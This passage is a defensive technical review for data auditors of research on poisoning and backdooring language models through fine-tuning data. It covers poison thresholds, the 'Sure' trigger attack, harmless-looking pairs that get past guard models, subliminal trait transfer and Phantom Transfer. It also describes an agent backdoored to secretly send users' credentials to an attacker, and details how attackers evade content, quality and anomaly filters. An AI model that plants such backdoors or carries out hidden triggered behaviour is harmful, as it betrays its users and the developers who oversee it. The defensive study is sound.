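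Many poisoning studies don't separate the effect of the poison rate from the effect of the number of poisoned examples. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on reasoning models became more successful as the poison rate rose, exceeding 80% success at a rate of 2%. If the dataset size stayed the same, the number of poisoned examples also rose and could explain the result equally well. Separating the two explanations requires varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples independently, as Souly and colleagues did.

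A low share of bad data can also make the problem harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on recipes, 10%, 20% or 30% of which were harmful fish recipes. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the question mentioned fish or the sea. These were more frequent when the share of harmful recipes was higher. An auditor who tested such a model only with general questions might conclude that the clean recipes had diluted the harmful ones enough to prevent misalignment.

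### Behaviours that need many more examples

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few backdoors and that complicated behaviour might take more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter agent. The backdoored agent does what the user asks, but when the trigger is present it also sends the user's credentials to an attacker without mentioning it. They did 161 fine-tuning runs, each with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones.

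The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the threshold was far higher. No run with fewer than 750 reached 90% success, even where those examples made up nearly half the data, and the backdoor became common only from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, so their test of the rule is weaker than the Llama test, which covered a hundredfold range. Their 90% standard is also strict. It would exclude an agent that leaked credentials in a third of triggered sessions, even though the data behind it would be unsafe. Some agents are also easier to backdoor, since 100 examples were enough in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test.

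Pre-training results also suggest that the figure of 250 may not apply to every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pre-training text, so the backdoor had to survive clean SFT and two further stages of training. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, it did so on only 1.4%. Covert loyalty to a particular person or organisation may have different requirements again. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) investigates this behaviour, which a later section discusses.

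### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, had it continue lists of numbers, and used its continuations as training labels. Every prompt included the same first name, and no label contained a word of German. A second model trained on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar examples from a model without the instructions, using prompts with other names or none, the second model answered 72% of prompts with the original name in German and none of the others.

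Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the hidden trait belongs with the task or with the name. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. They express this in a simplified model, in which L is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, m the number of poisoned examples and u the number of clean ones:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{m} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,u}}$$

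Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and a is much smaller than c. With no clean data, the last term is c/a, which is large, so L stays near zero. As similar clean data is added, that term shrinks toward zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/m), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples, m.

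The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced a success rate of 18%, and 1,500 produced 70%. The minimum also changed with the batch size, which the simplified model leaves out. At 500 poisoned examples, the backdoor appeared in some runs with batches of 128 or 256, but never with batches of 64 or fewer. Near the minimum, extra clean data did weaken the attack. Two runs with 25,000 clean examples peaked at success rates of 10% and 24%, and two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%.

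This happened in small models and mostly with an unusual kind of poison, so it is no reason to avoid clean data. But it means an auditor cannot show that a contractor's examples are harmless by training on them separately, because they may take effect only when combined with the developer's other data.

### Larger models may need less poison

Most of these thresholds come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the models companies deploy can be far larger. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to speak badly of a politician, or to write insecure code when a trigger was present.

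After five passes over the data, larger models had learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political slant. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it could have been chance (p = 0.129). That uncertainty matters here because the code backdoor was the only one of the three with a trigger. One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite pattern. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether its small versions were unusually easy to poison or its large ones unusually resistant.

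Hu and colleagues found a steeper trend in pre-training. They trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same 0.1% of poison. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This evidence suggests that a threshold measured on an 8-billion-parameter model is more likely to be too high than too low for a much bigger model, but it doesn't provide a formula for converting the threshold.

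### How much a filter has to catch

If an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, a filter can let some through and still defeat it. Suppose that a delivery contains k poisoned examples and that the filter's recall is r. The filter leaves (1 − r)k poisoned examples in the data. If the attack needs at least T of them, the auditor wants (1 − r)k to be smaller than T, or

$$r > 1 - \frac{T}{k}$$

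With T = 50, recall must exceed 90% if there are 500 poisoned examples and 95% if there are 1,000. The screening tool in the first section missed ten of 100 poisoned examples, which would have been good enough because ten is below 50.

| Poisoned examples in the delivery (k) | Recall needed if T = 50 | If T = 20 | If T = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 400 (all the work of one annotator) | 87.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
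| 500 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 2,000 (five bought accounts) | 97.5% | 99% | 99.5% |

The auditor does not know k, the number of poisoned examples, but provenance records can put an upper bound on it. If the contractor can show that no annotator wrote more than 400 examples, a single dishonest annotator cannot have supplied more than 400 poisoned ones. Someone who uploaded all 60,000 public examples could have poisoned thousands, and the auditor would then need higher recall than most filters can achieve. Hu and colleagues similarly say that filters for pre-training text would need nearly perfect recall. At their poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 500,000 documents were poisoned, so a filter would have to catch 99.5% of them to leave only 2,500.

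The formula can also help judge a published result. The filter caught 69% of Boisvert and colleagues' 1,242 recordings from poisoned websites. It would have needed to catch at least 82% if the threshold was 225, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect in their direct attack.

The formula should use the filter's recall on the attack in question. A filter might catch 95% of a test collection and still miss nearly everything from an attacker who wrote examples with that filter in mind. The number of missed examples also varies by chance. A filter with exactly 90% recall leaves an average of 50 out of 500 poisoned examples, so about half the time it would leave 50 or more. To have a 95% chance of leaving fewer than 50, it needs a recall of about 92%, even if misses are independent. They usually aren't independent, because one attacker's examples tend to resemble each other,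 and a filter that misses one may miss most of them.

A filter that catches 450 poisoned examples also reveals the attack. The auditor can look up who supplied them and remove everything else from the same source, including the 50 the filter missed. The formula matters most when nobody recognises the flagged examples as an attack, perhaps because a program deletes them automatically along with thousands of false positives.

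### Why T needs a margin

A threshold of 50 makes the boundary look sharper than it is. On the Llama curve, 20 poisoned examples give a success rate of about one in two, and an attack with 49 is almost at full strength. An auditor who wants to prevent the backdoor from working at all needs a threshold closer to ten. The slanted answers that Yan and colleagues tested also had a clear effect with only 26 examples.

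The attacker may also choose examples better than the experimenters did. Most studies pick the examples to poison at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) compared many different sets, keeping the model, clean data and number of poisoned examples the same, and found that attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. One test used nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones to make a model refuse ordinary requests. Random sets succeeded 20% of the time on average, and a carefully chosen set 80%.

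Choosing a set that well took hundreds of trial runs, which may be more than an annotator can run. The annotator would also have to guess the developer's model and clean data, though sets chosen for one model often beat random ones on others. Doubling the clean data stopped the chosen sets entirely when each update used the whole dataset, but with ordinary small batches some runs still reached 71%.

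Those nine examples worked partly because the model saw each of them 100 times, whereas Souly and colleagues trained Llama for a single pass. Extra passes can partly replace extra examples. Clarke and colleagues got similar results from 5,000 poisoned examples seen ten times and 50,000 seen once, with the clean data scaled to match. But Muhamed and colleagues found that filling the whole poisoned set with copies of their most effective example achieved nothing. Still, a developer who plans ten passes should use a lower T than one who plans a single pass.

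Chance in training also affects whether a backdoor takes hold. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four agents on the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, changing only the random seed. The attack succeeded 23% of the time against one agent and 99.7% against another, although their final training losses were almost identical. A single run without a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the number of poisoned examples is below the threshold.

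Because the auditor doesn't know what the attacker wants, T has to be based on the easiest attack that would do serious harm. If 20 examples can switch off refusals, the threshold of 750 for a credential-stealing agent is too high to use as T. For the invented mixture of 100,000 examples and a single pass of training, a T of 10 to 20 is easier to justify than 50. Against one annotator with 400 poisoned examples, the audit would then need a recall of at least 97.5% for a T of 10, or 95% for a T of 20.

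When the model will see a small dataset dozens of times, nine poisoned examples may be enough, or even two, as in some of the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, so no filter is likely to meet the target. But the auditor can check every example by hand, since reading 900 at a minute each takes 15 hours.

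## Screening the text for harmful content, and what passes

A content filter is a classifier, word list or model judge that removes examples whose text looks harmful. Many documented training pipelines run one alongside a filter for writing quality, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. Common choices include guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. How much poison a filter catches depends on its accuracy and on whether the developer gives it the label, the prompt or both.

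### What each view misses

These four examples are harmless stand-ins for the kinds of text a filter has to judge.

| Prompt | Label | Label alone | Prompt alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How can I break into my neighbour's shed while she's away?" | "Sure." | Harmless | Harmful | Agrees to help with a burglary |
| The same question | "I can't help with that." | Harmless | Harmful | Refuses, as it should |
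| "Which cleaning products should I keep apart?" | "Never mix bleach and ammonia, because the fumes are poisonous." | Possibly harmful | Harmless | Good safety advice |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | "About nine minutes for a firm yolk." | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

A filter that checks only the labels, which are the text the model learns to produce, passes the first row, because "Sure." looks the same after a burglar's question as after a request for a recipe. It may also delete the third row, where the word "poisonous" appears in sound advice.

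A filter that checks only the prompt flags both of the first two rows. The developer needs to keep the second, because examples like it teach the model what to refuse, and deleting every harmful prompt would remove them along with the poison. Only a filter that checks both the prompt and the response can tell the two rows apart.

The egg example looks clean in all three views because nothing in its text is harmful or wrong. It could still belong to an attack if its prompt contained a trigger, or if hundreds of labels shared a hidden pattern.

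### An attack whose labels only agree

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested an attack that exploits the weakness of label filters. Their attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful question containing a one-word trigger with the single-word label "Sure". The attacker also adds an equal number of other harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing when the trigger is absent. The rest of the dataset is ordinary instruction data.

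The researchers trained Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for one pass over datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. They then asked each model 100 new harmful questions, with and without the trigger. The original models had refused all of them, so any harmful answer had to come from the fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers took the median of three runs.

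The attack was close to full strength at about 50 poisoned examples. With that many or more, the Llama models began nearly every reply to a triggered question with "Sure", and in about 60% to 80% of cases went on to give a harmful answer. Without the trigger, they gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was about the same for both models and across dataset sizes, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Common words worked about as well as rare ones as triggers, so searching the prompts for strange words would be an unreliable defence.

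No training example contained a harmful answer, so the models must have generated the harmful answers themselves. Once a reply begins with "Sure", an answer is a more natural continuation than a refusal. A model that had learned to reproduce the label exactly would stop after that word.

When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples, it answered almost every triggered question with only "Sure" once more than about 50 examples were poisoned. The attack success rate was close to zero, although the model had clearly learned the trigger. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's more extensive safety training kept it from continuing, but they could not examine its internals. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and Souly and colleagues got it to answer harmful questions by training it on openly harmful labels, so a developer should not assume that a newer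 model would also stop at "Sure".

### Whether a filter would have caught it

Tan and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the poison rate, as they describe it, is below 1% and they expect content filters to pass the labels.

The first claim holds for only part of the tested range, because 50 poisoned examples make up less than 1% of a dataset only if it has more than 5,000 examples. The attacker also adds 50 harmful questions with refusals, so even in a dataset of 10,000, the attacker's 100 examples make up 1%.

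Tan and colleagues argue for the second claim but did not test it by running a content filter over their data. They acknowledge that they did not fully implement or benchmark the defences they propose. They are almost certainly right about filters that read only the labels, because "Sure" contains nothing to flag. But the prompts in the main version of the attack are openly harmful, so a filter that read them would find plenty to flag.

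Suppose the invented mixture of 100,000 examples includes 2,000 genuine refusals of harmful requests, and an annotator has added 50 "Sure" examples with their 50 matching refusals. A perfect filter for harmful prompts would flag 2,100 examples, only 50 of them poisoned. A perfect filter for harmful prompts whose labels don't refuse would flag just those 50. Real filters miss some examples and wrongly flag others, but the second list would still be far shorter and contain a much larger share of poison. The 50 examples would also stand out in a search for repeated labels, which a later section covers.

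### Poison made of harmless pairs

An attacker can avoid the pair check by making the prompts harmless too. Tan and colleagues tested this by removing every harmful prompt from the training data. The models still learned to say "Sure" after the trigger, but they needed about 150 poisoned examples instead of 50, and the behavior carried over less well to harmful questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered questions, compared with about 5% without the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate stayed near zero.

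On this evidence, a developer who checks pairs would force the attacker to use three times as many examples for about a quarter of the effect. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, also found that using "Sure" alone as the label for harmless prompts produced attack success rates of only 6% to 13% on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models often agreed and then refused anyway.

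Kong and colleagues had much more success with longer labels, which were complete, harmless answers that all began the same way. They compared this attack with five earlier ones that use openly harmful answers. Each dataset had 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they filtered the data, using the guard model DuoGuard on a strict setting that removed any example with an estimated risk above 5%.

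With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, filtering reduced the success rate of the five openly harmful attacks from between 64% and 75% of triggered questions to 17% or less. The success rate of the attack made of harmless pairs rose from 79% to 87%. On the other three models, that attack still succeeded on 69% to 85% of triggered questions after filtering.

That attack had advantages that an annotator might lack. The researchers trained the models on the data for 20 epochs and optimised the trigger on one of the models, though this could make the trigger look odd to a human reader. They also kept the dataset at 500 examples, so the results do not show how many harmless pairs the attack would need in a much larger one. Still, the poison passed a strict filter because no single example contained anything harmful.

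Other filters show the same contrast between openly harmful and harmless-looking text. Li and colleagues ran the guard model LlamaGuard over several sets of 100 examples. It flagged 87 of the openly harmful examples and none in three sets that looked harmless. Two of those three sets came from an ordinary public dataset, and the researchers had picked their examples because training on them weakens a model's refusals more than usual. LlamaGuard's failure to flag these two sets is less alarming than it looks, because they did little damage when mixed with 1,900 clean examples. They raised the trained models' average harmfulness by at most a third of a point on a five-point scale, compared with training on clean data alone.

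The flags a filter raises may have nothing to do with the poison. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation service over the datasets for eight attacks, and it flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset hid ten adversarial examples among 990 from HelpSteer, an ordinary public collection. The service flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a rambling passage about death, and none of the ten. The researchers deliberately chose attacks whose examples look harmless one at a time, which partly explains the missed poison but not the false alarms. At the same rate, the invented mixture would produce about 10,750 flags, which would take one reader about 180 hours to check at a minute each.

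### Filters for writing quality

Developers also score examples for quality and discard those with the lowest scores. Yan and colleagues had some success with this against clumsily slanted answers. Li and colleagues tested it on harmful data, using a model called DataMan to score 100 poisoned and 1,900 clean examples. The table shows how many of the 100 poisoned examples remained after the filter discarded part of the dataset.

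| Share of the dataset discarded | Openly harmful | Harmless-looking, picked from ordinary data (two sets) | Harmful, rewritten to score well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 95 and 98 | 100 |
| 50% | 6 | 88 and 83 | 100 |
| 90% | 0 | 32 and 39 | 91 |

Openly harmful examples tend to get low quality scores, so a fairly gentle quality filter removed most of them. It removed almost none of the examples that the researchers had rewritten to score well, and these kept much of their effect on the trained model. LlamaGuard flagged only seven of the 100 rewritten examples.

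Strict filtering can make poisoning worse. Discarding 90% of 2,000 examples left 200, of which 91 were rewritten poison, so the poison rate rose from 5% to about 45%. For one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average harmfulness score rose from 2.55 without filtering to 3.30 with it. When the same model was trained only on clean data, filtering lowered the score from 2.25 to 1.65. An auditor who tightens a quality filter should therefore check what it removes, because it may be deleting the clean examples that dilute the poison. These models were trained for five passes over a small dataset, so the effect could be weaker in a large mixture.

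The broadest test of quality filters comes from research on pre-training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran poisoned examples from three published attacks, along with the clean originals, through four public pipelines for cleaning web text and source code. The attacks targeted a film review classifier, a code-completion model, and a chatbot trained on human preferences between answers. The pipelines kept poisoned and clean versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in the case with the largest gap, they kept more of the poisoned versions.

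These pipelines mostly check a document's form, such as whether its lines end with punctuation or its code parses. Zhang and colleagues showed that such checks reveal little about content. They collected output from Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers, and found errors such as misused functions and broken logic in 66.5% of a sample of its code. The StarCoder2 pipeline passed 93.6% of the code, almost the same as the 95.0% it passed for unfiltered code from GitHub, and 65.2% of the Poison Fountain files that passed were faulty.

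Most of this evidence concerns filters not designed for SFT data, and the researchers did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output. A developer buying examples from a contractor would probably use other tools. But the finding applies to anyone who treats a public dataset as safer because its publisher has "cleaned" it, since this kind of cleaning removes badly formatted text but leaves well-formatted poison in place.

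Replacing the rules with a model that judges correctness may not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the written criteria that three human annotators had used to find faults in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans agreed with each other at 0.92, while the models agreed with the human verdicts at 0.16 to 0.57.

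### Detectors of unusual text

Anomaly detectors learn what most of the dataset looks like and flag text that differs from it, regardless of whether that text is harmful or well written. This could in principle catch harmless-looking poison, because the method doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's goal.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such detectors on user-contributed data. The attacker in their study wants the trained model to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 clean mathematics examples, the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one 14-billion-parameter model. The main experiments trained on both the prompts and the labels, which makes leaks easier, but poison still increased leaks in most cases with training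 only on the labels.

For the detection test, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples into the same clean data. They gave each detector the prompts, the labels and the pairs in turn, and had it flag the most unusual 2%. They scored the results by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

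It ranges from 0 to 1, and a check scores well only if both parts are high.

| Method | F1 on prompts | F1 on labels | F1 on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVDD (learned text representations) | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE (self-supervised model) | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK (text embeddings) | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | Not tested | Not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the nine detector settings caught no poison. The best, CVDD on the labels, had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. It would leave about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough to produce the leak. The detectors had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers matched the 2% cutoff to the true poison rate, which an auditor would not know.

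CVDD probably did best on the labels because many of the poisoned labels were mathematics questions, while clean labels contained solutions. It performed worse when also given the prompts, so more text does not always help a detector that looks for unusual wording.

DATE's recall on prompts was 40%, but that figure may rest on very few examples. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have discarded the most useful clue, since the poisoned prompts often repeated one another. The published figures are consistent with only five distinct poisoned prompts remaining, of which DATE found two while also flagging about 100 clean prompts.

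The language model judge read each pair and rated it for relevance, safety, confidentiality and similar qualities. It caught about 4% of the poisoned pairs, and fewer than 2% of its flags were correct. Each poisoned pair was a reasonable exchange about mathematics, so there was little for the judge to flag. The next section describes some poison that gets past even a judge told exactly what to look for.

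### Judging the prompt and label together

Content filters are still worth running because they work best against openly harmful labels, and a few dozen of those can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. If LlamaGuard's 87% recall held for a contractor's delivery, it would miss six or seven of 50 poisoned examples, which is below the strictest threshold of ten suggested in the previous section. But it would miss 52 of 400, which is too many, so the filter should also record who wrote each example it removes.

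The easiest improvement is to give the filter the prompt and the label together and look for harmful prompts whose label is not a refusal. Existing guard models can do this. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a model that classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. At detecting refusals, it beat the strongest open alternative by 21.2%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer model that can assess either a prompt or a response, and also identifies whether the response is a refusal.

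A guard model might well rate "Sure" as harmless even when given the burglar's question, because the word gives no help. An auditor who relied on that rating would miss the "Sure" attack, just as a label filter does. The auditor should instead combine the guard model's outputs and flag every example with a harmful prompt and a response that is not a refusal, even if the model rates the response harmless. Tan and colleagues did not try this check, so its recall on their examples is unknown. It would have to catch more than 80% of 50 poisoned examples to leave fewer than ten.

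Some flagged examples will be good ones. When someone asks for help with a burglary, an annotator might write a reply that talks them out of it, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. A person should therefore review the flagged examples before anyone deletes them. If most harmful prompts in the delivery have ordinary refusals, the list should be short enough to read in full.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models can classify a whole response as safe because it contains the wording of a refusal. Their training data may contribute to this. In two collections of responses to harmful prompts, about half of the responses were harmless refusals. One collection had no harmful responses that also counted as refusals, and the other had 114. A label that apologises and then answers the question anyway could therefore pass. Before relying on a guard model, the auditor can add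 apologies to some harmful answers and count how many it still flags.

The same paper describes a public test set from the WildGuard project, with 1,725 pairs in 13 categories of harm and separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. An auditor could use it to estimate how often the pair check misses a harmful prompt or mistakes an answer for a refusal. The estimate would be too low for poisoned data, because an attacker can run the same guard model beforehand and submit only the examples that pass.

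## Judging a dataset in which no single example is at fault

A dataset can be biased even when nobody could object to any example in it. Suppose a word appears in 0.5% of ordinary answers and 1% of an attacker's. A filter that checks each example separately cannot detect the difference, because any answer with the word in it could be an ordinary one. But about 50 of 10,000 ordinary answers would contain the word, give or take seven, compared with about 100 of the attacker's 10,000.

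An auditor could count words across the whole dataset but would need to know which word to count and how common it normally is. Training can pick up the pattern without this information because it adjusts the weights to fit all the labels together. The model may then connect the pattern with subjects that no example mentions.

### Traits hidden in a teacher model's wording

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, an effect they called "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any continuation that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", usually the same model without the instruction,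 on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student is often much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in an open model with 7 billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that process images. It cites the original work as showing that misaligned behaviour can also spread, most strongly when teacher and student share a base model.

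Researchers still disagree about how training on numbers can pass on a preference. One explanation is that a model computes every token's probability from the same internal state, so an instruction that makes "owl" more probable also slightly raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, including certain numbers. Training a student to produce those numbers would then make "owl" more probable too. Another group traced the effect to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that leaving those positions out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

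The first explanation would also account for why a shared base model matters, since a different model would link different tokens. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two student models on the same million number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student with the same base model as the teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student from another model family named them in only a few percent, up from none before training.

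A human reader would learn nothing from these lists. The auditor most needs to know which model wrote the labels and whether it is related to the model the developer is about to train.

An attacker may be able to poison a dataset just by selecting from genuine examples. In a method called logit-linear selection, the attacker picks examples that a model with the desired bias would be especially likely to produce. Feng and colleagues used it to transfer a love of owls through pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which record which of two answers people preferred. Because the selected examples are unaltered, their hashes would match the originals. The evidence for SFT data is weaker, since a later attempt to plant eight behaviours this way succeeded for at most four. Still, a developer who downloads a "filtered" version of a public dataset may want to compare it with the full one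 and ask why the rest is missing.

### Training settings that change the effect

The same number lists can be harmless in one training run and effective in another. Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

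Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the teacher's preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new lists.

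Feng and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point, because full fine-tuning did transfer the trait once there was enough data. But their main figures are close to a worst case, since they come from the learning rate that transferred the trait most. When they chose the rate at which the model best predicted unseen number lists, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs barely did.

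The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, can also affect how strongly a trained preference appears. Nief and colleagues used a particular system prompt when they trained a student to prefer wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt but in 12.9% when tested with none, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who trains a trial model therefore needs to copy the developer's settings, including the system prompt, or the trial may miss an effect that the real run produces.

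Backdoors can transfer through number lists too. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a certain kind of name, and students learned to do the same. But those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which suppliers of SFT data do not deliver. The backdoor also did not transfer with full fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, described in an earlier section, is better evidence of the risk to buyers because it needed only text.

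### Harmless facts that imply a persona

A dataset can also change a model through what its facts have in common. Betley, Cocola and colleagues described several such datasets in a 2025 paper on "weird generalization". Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count six in that paper. The best-known uses outdated bird names, and a model trained on it behaves as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another consists of facts about Adolf Hitler and leads the model to adopt his persona.

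Nobody would predict this from reading one old bird name. A single answer like that looks like a slip or a quaint choice, but a whole dataset of them looks like the work of someone from another century. According to one theory, a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning selects the one that fits the dataset. Other researchers attribute such effects to ordinary learning from data or to the geometry of the model's internals, and Ye and colleagues argue that there are too few examples so far to decide between the theories.

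Betley and colleagues also introduced the "inductive backdoor", in which the model infers the trigger or the behaviour from a pattern in the data. An auditor has some chance of finding an ordinary backdoor by searching the dataset, because it needs examples that contain the trigger, but the trigger of an inductive backdoor may not be in the dataset at all.

These effects can be unreliable. When Ye and colleagues trained on their datasets again, some had no side effect, and they say Betley and colleagues observed the same.

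### The Phantom Transfer attack

Number lists would look odd in a delivery of chatbot training data, and they work poorly when the teacher and student have different base models. *Phantom Transfer* describes an attack with neither weakness. The researchers told a teacher model to admire a particular target, then had it briefly answer the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. They used four main targets (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom) and two teachers, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

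The researchers then tried to remove every trace of the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to remove direct and indirect references. They then gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack and the target, had it rate each remaining example three times, and discarded any example it flagged as suspicious even once. The remaining examples looked like data for teaching short answers. In the United Kingdom set, for instance, one label gives 15 °C in Fahrenheit as "59°".

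The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on this data, then asked them 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Students trained on answers the same teacher gave when not told to admire anything almost never named the target. Most poisoned students named it often, whichever teacher had written the data. Later tests with three more models gave uneven results. An attack promoting Reagan succeeded on 96% of questions with Qwen3-14B but only 6% with Gemma-4-12B.

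The paper includes eleven defences that work on the data. One, a baseline, deleted 10% of the examples at random. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. Two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, and one used it to paraphrase every label. Four converted the examples into numerical representations and looked for clusters or outliers. The last was a classifier trained on real poison from all four attacks.

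The word-frequency check and the judge each had a basic version and an "oracle" version. The basic judge read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed anything that matched them. The oracle judge knew the target and how the attack worked. Across the four main targets, the word-frequency checks caught 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and the judges caught 0.1% to 5.8%. The basic versions flagged similar shares of the clean control data, 3.6% and 7.8%, so they barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones.

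The next table shows how often two of the students named the target after training on what each defence had left.

| Student | Target | 10% deleted at random | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
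| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

*Phantom Transfer* describes the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge but not for paraphrasing. A fall from 78% to 24% is substantial, but a developer could not rely on paraphrasing, given the rise from 36% to 52% in the last row. Paraphrasing also replaces every label the developer paid for.

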